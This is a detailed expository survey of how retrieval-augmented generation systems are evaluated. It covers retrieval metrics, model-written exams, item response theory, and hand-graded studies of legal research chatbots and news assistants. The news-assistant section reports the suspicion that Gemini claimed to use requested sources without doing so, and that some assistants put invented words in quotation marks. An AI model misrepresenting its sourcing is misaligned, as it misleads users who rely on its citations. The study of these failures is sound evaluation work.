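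Such measures can predict answer quality poorly. In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared them with how well a reader model answered when given 50 passages. When the measures used human relevance labels, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.01 and 0.22 across five tasks. The labels were crude because they marked whole Wikipedia pages, and the researchers counted every passage on a marked page as relevant.

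Salemi and Zamani proposed eRAG, which has the system's own reader answer the question from each retrieved passage alone and uses the answer's score as the passage's label. A standard measure such as precision then combines the labels. This raised tau to between 0.30 and 0.64, and it ran about 2.5 times as fast as answering from all the passages together. But if the reader can answer a question without the passages, it will tend to be right from any one of them and also from all 50, which raises the correlation without reflecting the quality of retrieval. The reader was also a version of T5 with only 60 million parameters.

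Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, tested a different measure on six newer models and five question sets. Their measure, UDCG, also counts the harm done by distractors. It starts from the same probability as Cuconasu and colleagues' distracting effect, the chance that the model answers from a single passage instead of replying "NO-RESPONSE". A passage's utility is

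u = R × (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE))

where R is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A passage without the answer that still tempts the model to reply therefore gets a large negative value. The measure averages the positive utilities over the k passages, adds one third of the average negative utility, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

UDCG = σ( Σu⁺/k + Σu⁻/(3k) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

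Suppose one of five passages contains the answer and has utility 0.9, and the other four have utility −0.1 each. The sum inside σ is 0.18 − 0.027 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.538. Replacing one of the weak distractors with a strong one at −0.9 lowers the sum to 0.10 and UDCG to 0.525. Precision is 1/5 in both cases.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation with answer quality was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for precision and 0.64 for UDCG, so the simplest measure already had most of the predictive power. eRAG did badly, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. Trappolini and colleagues attribute this to its not accounting for distractors and to the word-overlap score they used for its labels. Their design may be another reason. They compared ten sets of passages for the same question, which removed the advantage eRAG gets from questions whose answers the reader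 already knows.

Their grading also makes every measure that rewards relevant passages look better. An answer counted as correct only if at least one passage contained it, and they arranged for half of the sets of passages to contain no answer. In real use, some answers from memory would be right, which would weaken the link between relevant passages and correct answers. They didn't test questions that need several passages, where judging each passage alone is least suitable. Neither the line about FitBand nor the line about Mumbai answers the wearable question by itself, so a careful reader would decline to answer from either one alone. A measure that scores passages one at a time would therefore rate both lines as useless, even though the answer requires both.

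All of these measures need labels or reference answers. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict the quality of individual answers from signals available while a system is running, such as the top retrieval score. No single retriever signal had a rank correlation above 0.3 with answer quality on Natural Questions. In one of their examples, a model with no passage correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the player with the most NBA MVP awards, but it answered incorrectly when given a relevant passage that described the record but had lost his name.

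Retrieval scores work better for choosing between retrievers than for predicting the quality of single answers. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Martin and colleagues tested 15 retrieval set-ups with four ways of writing answers. One of their tasks, from the 2024 NeuCLIR evaluation, asks for reports drawn from ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. They scored the reports by coverage, the share of expected facts that appear with a proper citation, and scored the retrievers on the same facts with three measures. The table gives the range of correlations between these scores and coverage across the 15 set-ups.

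| How the system searched | Correlation of retrieval score and report coverage |
|---|---|
| One query | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Three queries | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Ten queries | 0.33 to 0.46 |
| Repeated rounds, each based on what was still missing | 0.14 to 0.29 |

These figures come from averages over 19 topics. When Samuel and colleagues compared individual topics, the one-query correlations fell to between 0.43 and 0.56. On a second task, with shorter questions, the ten-query system had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, higher than those of the one-query system. More queries therefore don't always weaken the correlation. They ran the system with repeated rounds only on NeuCLIR.

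### When the reader writes the searches

The table's last row is for a system in which the language model decides what to search for. This helped with a plain keyword retriever, where the system covered 49.0% of the expected facts against 44.9% for the one-query system, but hurt with one of the best retrieval set-ups, where it covered 54.6% against 61.1%. Samuel and colleagues explain that the model has to adapt its queries to the search engine, using exact words for a keyword retriever and broader concepts for a vector-based one.

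In such systems, the accuracy formula still holds, but P(sufficient) depends on the reader as well as the retriever. Suppose reader A answers 95% of questions correctly when it has sufficient text and reader B 88%, and each gets 20% right otherwise. Both use the same search engine, but A's queries bring back sufficient text for 50% of questions and B's for 70%. A's overall accuracy is 0.475 + 0.10, or 57.5%, and B's is 0.616 + 0.06, or 67.6%. A reading test would favour A by seven points, and a test of the search engine on fixed queries would show no difference between the two systems.

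*RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to break the question into smaller ones, searches, picks out the useful evidence, reasons from it and revises the plan, until it decides that it has enough evidence. An early mistake spreads, since badly chosen evidence can send the next search in the wrong direction.

To test the steps separately, they ran several agents on hard research questions and turned the logs into 255 multiple-choice items in English and Chinese. The items cover planning, extracting evidence, reasoning from evidence and coping with unreliable results. An ordinary reading test covers parts of the middle two. A model can be good at one and poor at another:

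| Share of items answered exactly right | GPT-4o | Qwen-Plus without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting statements that the evidence doesn't support | 50.9% | 35.9% |
| Planning a direct route to the answer | 35.3% | 49.0% |

Each of these rows is based on only about 50 items. GPT-4o recognised 97.3% of the time that the search results were too poor to answer from, but it identified the exact set of less credible sources only 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues report that, among models that reason at length, those with higher scores on the items also did better end to end. The items test whether a model recognises a good plan, which is easier than writing one. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

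A team can still separate the terms of the formula for an agent, but it has to do so for each model. It needs to log everything the agent retrieved and, as Joren and colleagues did, measure accuracy separately for questions where the retrieved text was sufficient and questions where it wasn't. It can't reuse P(sufficient) from a test with another reader, because a different model would have searched for different things.

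## Exams that a model writes from the documents

All the tests described so far need questions with known answers, and a team that wants to search its own manuals or policies usually has none. Hiring people to write them is expensive, and users' questions arrive only after launch. Many teams therefore have a language model write the questions from the documents.

### From a chunk of text to a graded answer

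The method has five steps:

1. The team cuts its documents into chunks and picks some of them, at random or by topic.
2. A language model reads one chunk at a time and writes a question with its answer.
3. Programs throw out faulty questions.
4. Each system under test answers the questions that remain.
5. A program or an LLM judge compares the replies with the answers from step 2.

The questions make a custom reading test if the team supplies the source chunk in step 4, and an end-to-end test if the system has to search for it.

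In *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation*, researchers at Amazon ran both kinds on four collections: 1,249 troubleshooting pages for Amazon's cloud service, 13,000 abstracts of research papers, 977 StackExchange questions with their top answers, and 188 annual filings by US companies. Llama 2 70B wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Filters removed questions that mentioned "the documentation" or "the paper", or whose wrong options were too similar to the right one, leaving between 148 and 515 questions per collection. The model put the right option first about 40% of the time, so the researchers shuffled the options.

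Some flawed questions passed the filters. One asks about an equation "as presented in the reference", without naming the reference. Another asks for the measurement date of a company's pension obligations but gives no year, although the collection holds many years of filings. A reader given the source chunk can answer both, but the questions don't give a retriever enough information to find that chunk, as with the SQuAD questions that made sense only beside their paragraph.

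The table gives accuracy averaged over the four exams. The middle column is for the retriever with the best average, which combines keyword and vector search.

| Reader | No documents | Retrieved chunks | Source chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.2% | 64.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.3% | 63.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.3% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the longest option would score 36% to 42%. The readers got about half the questions right without any documents, so much of every score comes from memory and clues in the options. On the research abstracts, Llama 2 70B did slightly better with retrieved chunks (77.7%) than with the source chunk (76.0%), probably because other abstracts sometimes explained the point better.

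The researchers concluded that a better retriever often helps more than a larger model. Replacing the weakest retriever with the best one raised Mistral's average by 14.6 points, and then replacing Mistral with Llama 2 70B added another 7.2. All three reader models date from 2023.

### Questions that tell systems apart

One of the paper's examples shows how a question can be useless for comparing systems. It asks which metric an engineer should use to track both the total storage and the number of objects in each storage bucket. The source page lists one metric for the size and another for the count. Both are among the options, but the answer key counts only the size metric as correct. Even a system that interpreted the page perfectly would have little basis for choosing it over the other, so a strong system might do hardly better than a weak one.

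Item response theory, a framework from psychometrics, finds such questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It models the chance that a system answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−d(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination d sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, and g is the chance of guessing right. A program estimates all these values jointly from the record of which systems answered which questions correctly.

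Suppose two questions both have b = 0.5 and g = 0.25, but one has d = 1.5 and the other, perhaps the storage question, has d = 0.1. These are the highest and lowest values of d the researchers allowed.

| Question | Weak system (θ = −1) | Strong system (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1.5 | 32% | 76% |
| d = 0.1 | 60% | 63% |

The first question separates the two systems by 44 points and the second by 4, so the second adds almost nothing but noise to a comparison. The researchers measure this with an information function, where p is the probability from the first formula:

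I(θ) = d² × ((p − g) / (1 − g))² × (1 − p) / p

For a system whose ability equals the difficulty, p is 0.625 in both cases and I is 0.15 × d², which gives 0.34 for the first question and 0.0015 for the second. The researchers repeatedly dropped the least discriminating questions, about a tenth each time, and refitted the model. The exams on abstracts and troubleshooting pages became steadily more informative, mostly about weak and mid-level systems. The exam on company filings improved unevenly.

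They also split each system's ability into a sum of three parts, one for the language model, one for the retriever and one for the number of worked examples in the prompt. A team can then compare retrievers without testing every combination. But this assumes that a retriever helps every language model equally. On the StackExchange exam, one vector-based retriever added 23.6 points to Mistral's closed-book accuracy and 37.5 to Llama 2 70B's. The additive model also predicted individual answers only a little better than always guessing the average score, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 compared with 0.47 to 0.49.

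The approach has since spread. *LiveRAG* (2025) publishes item response estimates for 895 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, so that teams can choose questions by difficulty. High discrimination (d) doesn't prove that a question is good, because a question that only tests memory can also have a high d. Models with more knowledge will get it right more often. Teams also can't use item response theory to find out whether their exam ranks systems as real questions would.

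### Model-written questions against human ones

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) ranked the same RAG systems twice, once with human questions and once with questions that GPT-4o had written from the same documents. They used four datasets with about 100 questions of each kind. The two public datasets were SQuAD and ASQA, which contains ambiguous questions with long answers. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, contained questions that people had asked internal chatbots at the software company Pegasystems.

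In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and only the retriever's settings changed. The retriever returned up to one, five or ten chunks, or ten chunks with no minimum similarity to the question. In the second, the retriever stayed the same and the generator was one of five language models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or a 7-billion-parameter Llama, which was missing for Sales.

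The study measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives averages over the scoring metrics.

| Dataset | Tau, retriever settings | Tau, generators |
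|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| ASQA | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Launchpad | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| Sales | 0.56 | −0.33 |

The averages over the four datasets are 0.60 and about −0.02. Excluding ties, the two kinds of questions ranked pairs of retriever settings in the same order about 80% of the time, and pairs of generators in the same order about half the time, which is no better than chance.

The study concludes that model-written questions rank retriever settings reliably, but this overstates the evidence. With only four settings, a random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24. The ranking was also easy to reproduce, because more text generally gave better answers on both kinds of questions. The evidence that the questions fail to rank generators is stronger because the failure appeared across datasets and metrics, although it comes from only five systems.

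Van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is task mismatch. GPT-4o's questions were mostly more specific than people's. For example, one human question in ASQA is "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", whose answer depends on the year, while one of GPT-4o's was about which award an actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. On SQuAD the mismatch was in the answers, since the human ones average four words and GPT-4o's were full sentences. A better generator has less chance to outperform a weaker one when the questions are simple and specific.

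The second explanation is stylistic bias. GPT-4o both wrote and took the exam, so replies in its own style may have matched the reference answers better. This bias couldn't affect the first experiment, where one model wrote every reply. But bias in the reference answers doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the generator rankings also disagreed on faithfulness and answer relevance, which are scored without a reference answer. An exam written by a model that isn't being ranked would help separate the two explanations.

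The human benchmark for Launchpad and Sales also reflected a model's style, because experts produced its reference answers by editing a chatbot's replies. Those answers may favor generators that write like the chatbot, which could explain some of the disagreement.

These results are most troubling for a team that uses a custom reading test to choose its reader. The study always used retrieval, so it didn't test readers on gold passages alone, but such a test would use the same questions and reference answers.

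The systems also scored lower on human questions. The top-ranked chunk was usually enough to answer a model-written question, whereas human questions often needed more than one chunk. A model-written exam will therefore tend to overstate P(sufficient), the chance that retrieval supplies enough text. A common filter, which keeps a question only if a search for it returns the passage it came from, probably makes this worse because it also removes the questions that the retriever would have failed on. Van Elburg's team did not use this filter.

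### What students and encyclopedia readers type

How people phrase their questions can matter more when choosing a search method than when choosing the number of chunks to retrieve. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from a Warsaw university faculty's web pages with 322 questions from a survey of the faculty's students. The model's questions, such as "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", averaged 15.7 words. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, and some were as short as "Timetable?"

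The table shows how often the right page was among the top five results. The student column covers the 165 questions that had a right page.

| Search method | Model-written questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Vectors (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Vectors and keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A team with only the model's questions would have chosen the third method, which took eight times as long as the first and was no better for students. Kucia and Gawlik call the ranking inverted, but 54.5% and 52.7% differ by three questions, so the methods are better described as tied. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%, because a quarter of these questions were about the academic calendar.

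No single page could answer the other 157 student questions. Many needed live data or personal details, and the right response would often have been to decline or refer the student to a person. Like the original SQuAD, an exam written from the documents can't test whether a system declines when it should unless its makers add unanswerable questions. People may also write more tersely in a survey form than to a chatbot, which would bias the survey.

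*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used real search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia to test whether a language model should rewrite each query before searching, for example by drafting an imaginary answer and looking for text that resembles it. With model-written queries, over 90% of searches appeared to need this rewriting. On 1,000 real queries, a plain search with vectors and keywords already returned something for 72.2%, so 27.8% needed rewriting. Drafting imaginary answers raised the share of queries with results to 86.4%, but took 96 seconds per query instead of 37.

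The contrast between 90% and 27.8% probably exaggerates the difference. From the coverage figures in the paper, plain search seems to have failed on about 40% of the model-written keyword queries, which is the fairer figure to compare with 27.8%. The measure also counts a search as successful if it returns any documents. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because rewriting gained 32.9 points on those queries and only 14.2 on real ones.

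The two studies found opposite errors. In Warsaw, the model's long questions made keyword matching look more useful than it was. In Denmark, real users typed short topic names that keyword matching handled well, and the model's queries made plain search look worse than it was. A team therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule, so it needs some questions from its own users. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 of these before launch.

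### Examining the text instead of the reader

In a reading test, the passage stays fixed and the readers vary. An evaluator can also keep the reader and the questions fixed and vary the text, so that the score measures how informative each text is. Sander and Dietz (2021), in *EXAM*, proposed this for systems that compile an article on a topic such as Darwin's theory of evolution. The system never sees the questions. Afterwards, a question-answering model tries to answer them from the article, and

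EXAM score = questions answered correctly from the article / all questions for that topic

Sander and Dietz tested EXAM on 16 systems from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. The systems had assembled articles of 20 Wikipedia paragraphs each. The 2,320 questions came from middle-school textbooks and covered 131 topics. The ranking by EXAM score had a Kendall's tau of 0.56 to 0.57 with the official rankings, which relied on people's judgments of relevance. ROUGE, which measured each article's word overlap with the textbook chapter, had a tau of about zero, partly because Wikipedia and school textbooks use different words for the same facts.

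The scores were very low. The best systems got 0.17, and so did the textbook chapters that the questions came from. A weak question-answering model can still rank articles, because it lowers all their scores, but it makes small differences hard to see. Seven of the 16 systems were within the margin of error of the textbook. The system with the worst score on the official measures, 0.01, still got 0.13 on EXAM. Running the question-answering model with no article would show how much of that 0.13 it could get by itself.

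### Coverage of the passages and of the report

*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRUX, a framework that uses such an exam to score both the retrieved passages and the report that a model writes from them. CRUX starts from human-written summaries of groups of news articles, 50 from the DUC collection and 100 from Multi-News. From each summary, Llama 3.1 70B writes a report request and 10 or 15 sub-questions. The same model rates from 0 to 5 how well a text answers each sub-question, and a rating of 3 or more counts as answered. Coverage is the share of sub-questions answered. A set of passages answers a sub-question if at least one passage does.

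One summary describes a school graduation in New Hampshire where the top student ended his speech with a surprise group dance. Two of its ten sub-questions were dropped because the source passages didn't contain the answers. Three passages together contain the answers to the other eight. A search that returned only the first and third passages would cover six of the eight, for a coverage of 75%.

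For each request, the researchers also built an ideal context, a small set of passages that answers every sub-question and so has 100% coverage. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote reports from different inputs.

| What the report writer received | Report coverage, DUC | Report coverage, Multi-News |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 26.7% | 21.4% |
| Passages from BM25 | 35.8% | 38.2% |
| Passages from the best retrieval set-up | 44.6% | 46.4% |
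| Ideal passages | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| Human summary, scored in place of a report | 95.3% | 94.1% |

On DUC, replacing the best retrieved passages with ideal ones raised coverage by 20 points, but the reports' coverage was still 30.7 points below the human summary's. The ideal passages answered every sub-question, so Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the reports, left out about a third of what it was given. A test with one short answer per passage would miss this kind of reading failure. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might omit less.

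Passage coverage predicted report coverage fairly well. When each context had as many passages as the ideal context, the tau between the two measures across retrieval set-ups was 0.68 on DUC and 0.84 on Multi-News. With 20 passages, it fell to 0.60 and 0.56. In a separate comparison on DUC, passage coverage predicted report coverage better than nDCG did, with a tau of 0.68 against 0.56.

The judge makes mistakes, mostly by being too strict. It credited the graduation summary with only four of the eight answers, and one of the answers it rejected was the song the students danced to, which the summary names. Three people who read 30 of the DUC reports largely agreed with the judge on coverage, with a correlation of at least 0.8. But for single passages, the judge found an answer in only about 40% of the cases where people did.

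Coverage measures completeness and misses most other faults. A report that answers every sub-question and adds three invented claims still scores 100%. CRUX can even credit a false answer, because its judge is given the question and the text but no reference answer. Some of the 26.7% coverage for reports written without passages may therefore come from plausible inventions. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that CRUX is limited in assessing factual correctness. EXAM is stricter because it has an answer key, so a false statement lowers the score if it leads the question-answering model to the wrong option. Neither method penalizes a false statement that no question covers.

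Both approaches also need a defense against padding. Sander and Dietz suggest limiting the length of the articles. CRUX adds a density score, which divides coverage by the number of tokens, compares the result with that of the ideal passages and takes the square root. If two reports have equal coverage and one is twice as long, the longer one's density is 0.71 times the other's. One report from the study, on the 1998 US budget negotiations, finishes its subject and then comments at length on its word count and clear style. Density penalizes those extra sentences, but it would penalize true and useful sentences of the same length equally.

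Claim-based faithfulness scores can detect invented sentences but not missing facts, so a team that evaluates long reports also needs a score for omissions.

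## Legal research tools, news assistants and the answers users receive

Unlike an exam marker, someone using a finished product has no answer key. They see only a few paragraphs of text, usually with links, and have to decide whether to rely on them. In two large studies, professionals in law and news checked such answers by hand.

### Legal research tools

By early 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, were selling chatbots that search their databases and answer in prose. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products in *Hallucination-Free?*. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guidance articles by the company's own lawyers.

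The researchers registered 202 questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones failed. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into each product by hand between March and May 2024.

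They judged whether each answer was correct and whether its citations supported it. Their own example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which it does:

| Reply | Citation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
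| No | Any | Hallucinated |
| Declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

This standard is stricter than faithfulness. A reply that accurately reports a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction is faithful to its input, but Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination because the case doesn't govern the question.

Three people with legal expertise graded the replies. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of them and gave the same label to 41 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about 37% here.

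| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But the direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

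Part of Westlaw's high error rate comes from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, because longer answers have more claims that can be wrong. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words and made errors at the same rate per word, the share of its answers with at least one error would have risen from 21% to about 31%. Length therefore accounts for about 10 of the 23 percentage points between the two products.

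The products show which documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and infer likely causes for each hallucination. The table converts the share of hallucinations attributed to each cause into hallucinations per 100 questions. One hallucination can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than the hallucination rates.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
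|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| The answer relied on a source that didn't apply | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| The model reasoned badly from its sources | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 16 more questions per 100 than Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors account for 15 of those 16. A reading test on legal text would probably have ranked the two products correctly, if anyone had been able to run one on the models inside them. It would have been a poor guide to their hallucination rates, because both products would still have hallucinated on at least 12 or 13 questions per 100 without any reasoning errors.

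These rates come from difficult questions, and Magesh and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the tools fail on the questions lawyers typically ask. LexisNexis has replaced the version they tested.

### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, covers tools used by a wider public. In May and June 2025, 22 of the EBU's public broadcasters, in 18 countries, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

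In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion (wording that implied a view absent from the source) and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead the reader.

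Of all the replies, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of any size. The table gives significant issues by assistant. The factual error column comes from the counts in the study's appendix and excludes misquotation, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Factual errors | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
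| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most faulty answers overall but the fewest significant factual errors, although its lead over Perplexity on factual errors could be due to chance. A buyer who considered only factual accuracy, which is what an ordinary reading score measures, would have had no reason to avoid it. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found all 26 planted facts in one of the long-input tests described earlier. In the news study, 42% of its replies gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it attributed a claim to a named source, as in "according to Radio France", but linked to a different outlet or gave no link.

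The broadcasters' prompt probably caused some of this. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini claimed to do so without doing it. Few users would type such a request, so the 72% figure may not apply to ordinary use. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants off their sites, which should have made the answers better than usual.

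The graders also had a stake in the results, because they were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the same report calls for more control over how that work is used. The share of replies with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating organizations. Differences in how strictly the journalists graded account for some of that range, and differences between languages may account for some too. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed when grading the same reply.

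Leaving sourcing aside, the questions that most resembled a reading test caused the least trouble. Only 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of replies about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake question also had a one-number answer, but the number had kept changing as the news developed.

The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. Among the replies the BBC graded, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. That drop is too large to be chance, but the later questions were chosen further in advance, which left out the fastest-moving stories. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance.

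*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 45% figure from 2025. It also reported that 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year before.

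### Which errors a reading test would find

Both studies describe individual errors in enough detail to sort them by whether a reading test could have caught them.

| Error | Example | Would a reading test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread passage | Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the game Second Life. The passage described an announcement by the defendant. | Yes |
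| Wrong document | Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. | No |
| Outdated document | Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. | No |
| Overruled authority | Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test to abortion laws. It cited a valid case that describes the test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. | No |
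| False premise | Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. | No |
| Incomplete answer | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. Its source says that researchers had enough data to study only 29 of the 219, and that 25 of those 29 were worse because of climate change. | No, if the reference answer is "25" |
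| Citation that doesn't support its sentence | ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. The Swiss article it cited says that the EU is reluctant to criticize Hungary. | Only if the test scores citations |

Even the "yes" in the first row depends on the passages in the test. Court opinions set out what each side argued before they say what the court decided, and Westlaw's tool repeatedly confused the two. Readers of a Wikipedia paragraph rarely have to keep track of who is speaking, so a model could do very well on SQuAD and still have this weakness.

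When the system answered from the outdated and overruled sources, the reader may have done what a reading test rewards. If a 2006 article says that a vaccine trial is underway in Oxford, repeating that claim is a faithful answer. A test could check whether the reader notices the date if the test's makers left it in the passage and asked about the present.

The legal tools were most accurate on the 22 questions with false premises, and they often corrected the user. False premises therefore caused less trouble than the Wilgarten example suggests. Ask Practical Law AI also seldom hallucinated on these questions, but only because it declined most of them.

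The weather example is partly a misreading because it describes all 219 events as analyzed, which could lead a reader to conclude that climate change played a role in 11% of them. The figure was 86% among the events that researchers could study. A test question asking for the share would have caught the error, but one asking how many events climate change had intensified would not. Some errors fit two rows. For example, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis and, in the same reply, that he had died on April 21, 2025.

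In the news study, sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues, affecting 31% of replies, compared with 20% for accuracy. A reading test that marks only the answer does not measure sourcing.

### Answers of fifty words

The replies in these studies are also much longer than the answers most reading tests ask for. Rosenthal and colleagues built CLAPnq from the questions in Natural Questions that had a relevant paragraph but no short answer. Annotators marked the relevant sentences and wrote an answer from them. The answers average 57 words in two or three sentences, about a third the length of the passage, and often join parts of it that aren't next to each other. For example, the answer about the story of "call of duty zombie" combines the game's setting in 2065 with a sentence about its zombie modes from the end of the paragraph.

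Rosenthal and colleagues wanted each answer in CLAPnq to be faithful to the passage, concise, complete and cohesive. Answering "32" to a question about the number of Ottoman provinces meets all four criteria almost automatically. In a 57-word answer the criteria conflict, because adding detail makes the answer more complete but less concise. CLAPnq has 4,946 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Evaluators can use it to test the retriever alone, the reader with the gold passage, or the whole system.

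String-matching scores already penalize full-sentence answers when the reference answer is short. Longer references don't solve the problem, because two good answers can share few words. One of the legal questions concerned a California case in which a trial court refused to enforce a covenant restricting the use of a building and the appeal court reversed that decision. A reference answer could be "The covenant was enforceable because the appeal court reversed the trial court's finding."

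| Reply | Right? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The covenant was unenforceable because the appeal court upheld the trial court's finding. | no | 0.80 |
| On appeal, the judges overturned the lower court and held that the restriction could be enforced. | yes | 0.17 |

Not counting "the", the wrong reply shares eight of its ten words with the reference, and the right one shares two of its thirteen. ROUGE-L, a common score for longer texts, counts the words that two texts share in the same order, and gives the same results here.

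People's answers don't match each other closely on such scores either. When a second CLAPnq annotator changed the first one's answer, the two versions had an average ROUGE-L of 0.67, even though the second annotator could see the first answer. On ELI5, which collects answers from a Reddit forum, different people's answers to the same question scored 0.16, so a system could write excellent answers and score no higher.

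*GaRAGe* (2025) tests models' use of sources as well as their answers, pairing realistic questions with passages that people have annotated for relevance. The best result on its main factuality score, which counts support only from the relevant passages, was 60%. No model declined more than 31% of the questions it should have declined. The best F1 for attribution, which compares the passages a model cites with the relevant ones, was 58.9%.

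### What LLM judges fix and what they add

An LLM judge can recognize that "overturned" and "reversed" mean the same thing here, so it would grade both replies about the covenant correctly if it read them carefully. It can also check long answers claim by claim, which makes it practical to grade thousands of them, whereas journalists in the news study reported that checking a single reply could take several hours.

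But a judge that compares only meaning can accept serious errors. Perplexity quoted a British union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", when the BBC had quoted her as saying "savage pay cuts". Such a judge would accept the paraphrase, but putting invented words in quotation marks is a serious fault in journalism. A string comparison against the source would catch it.

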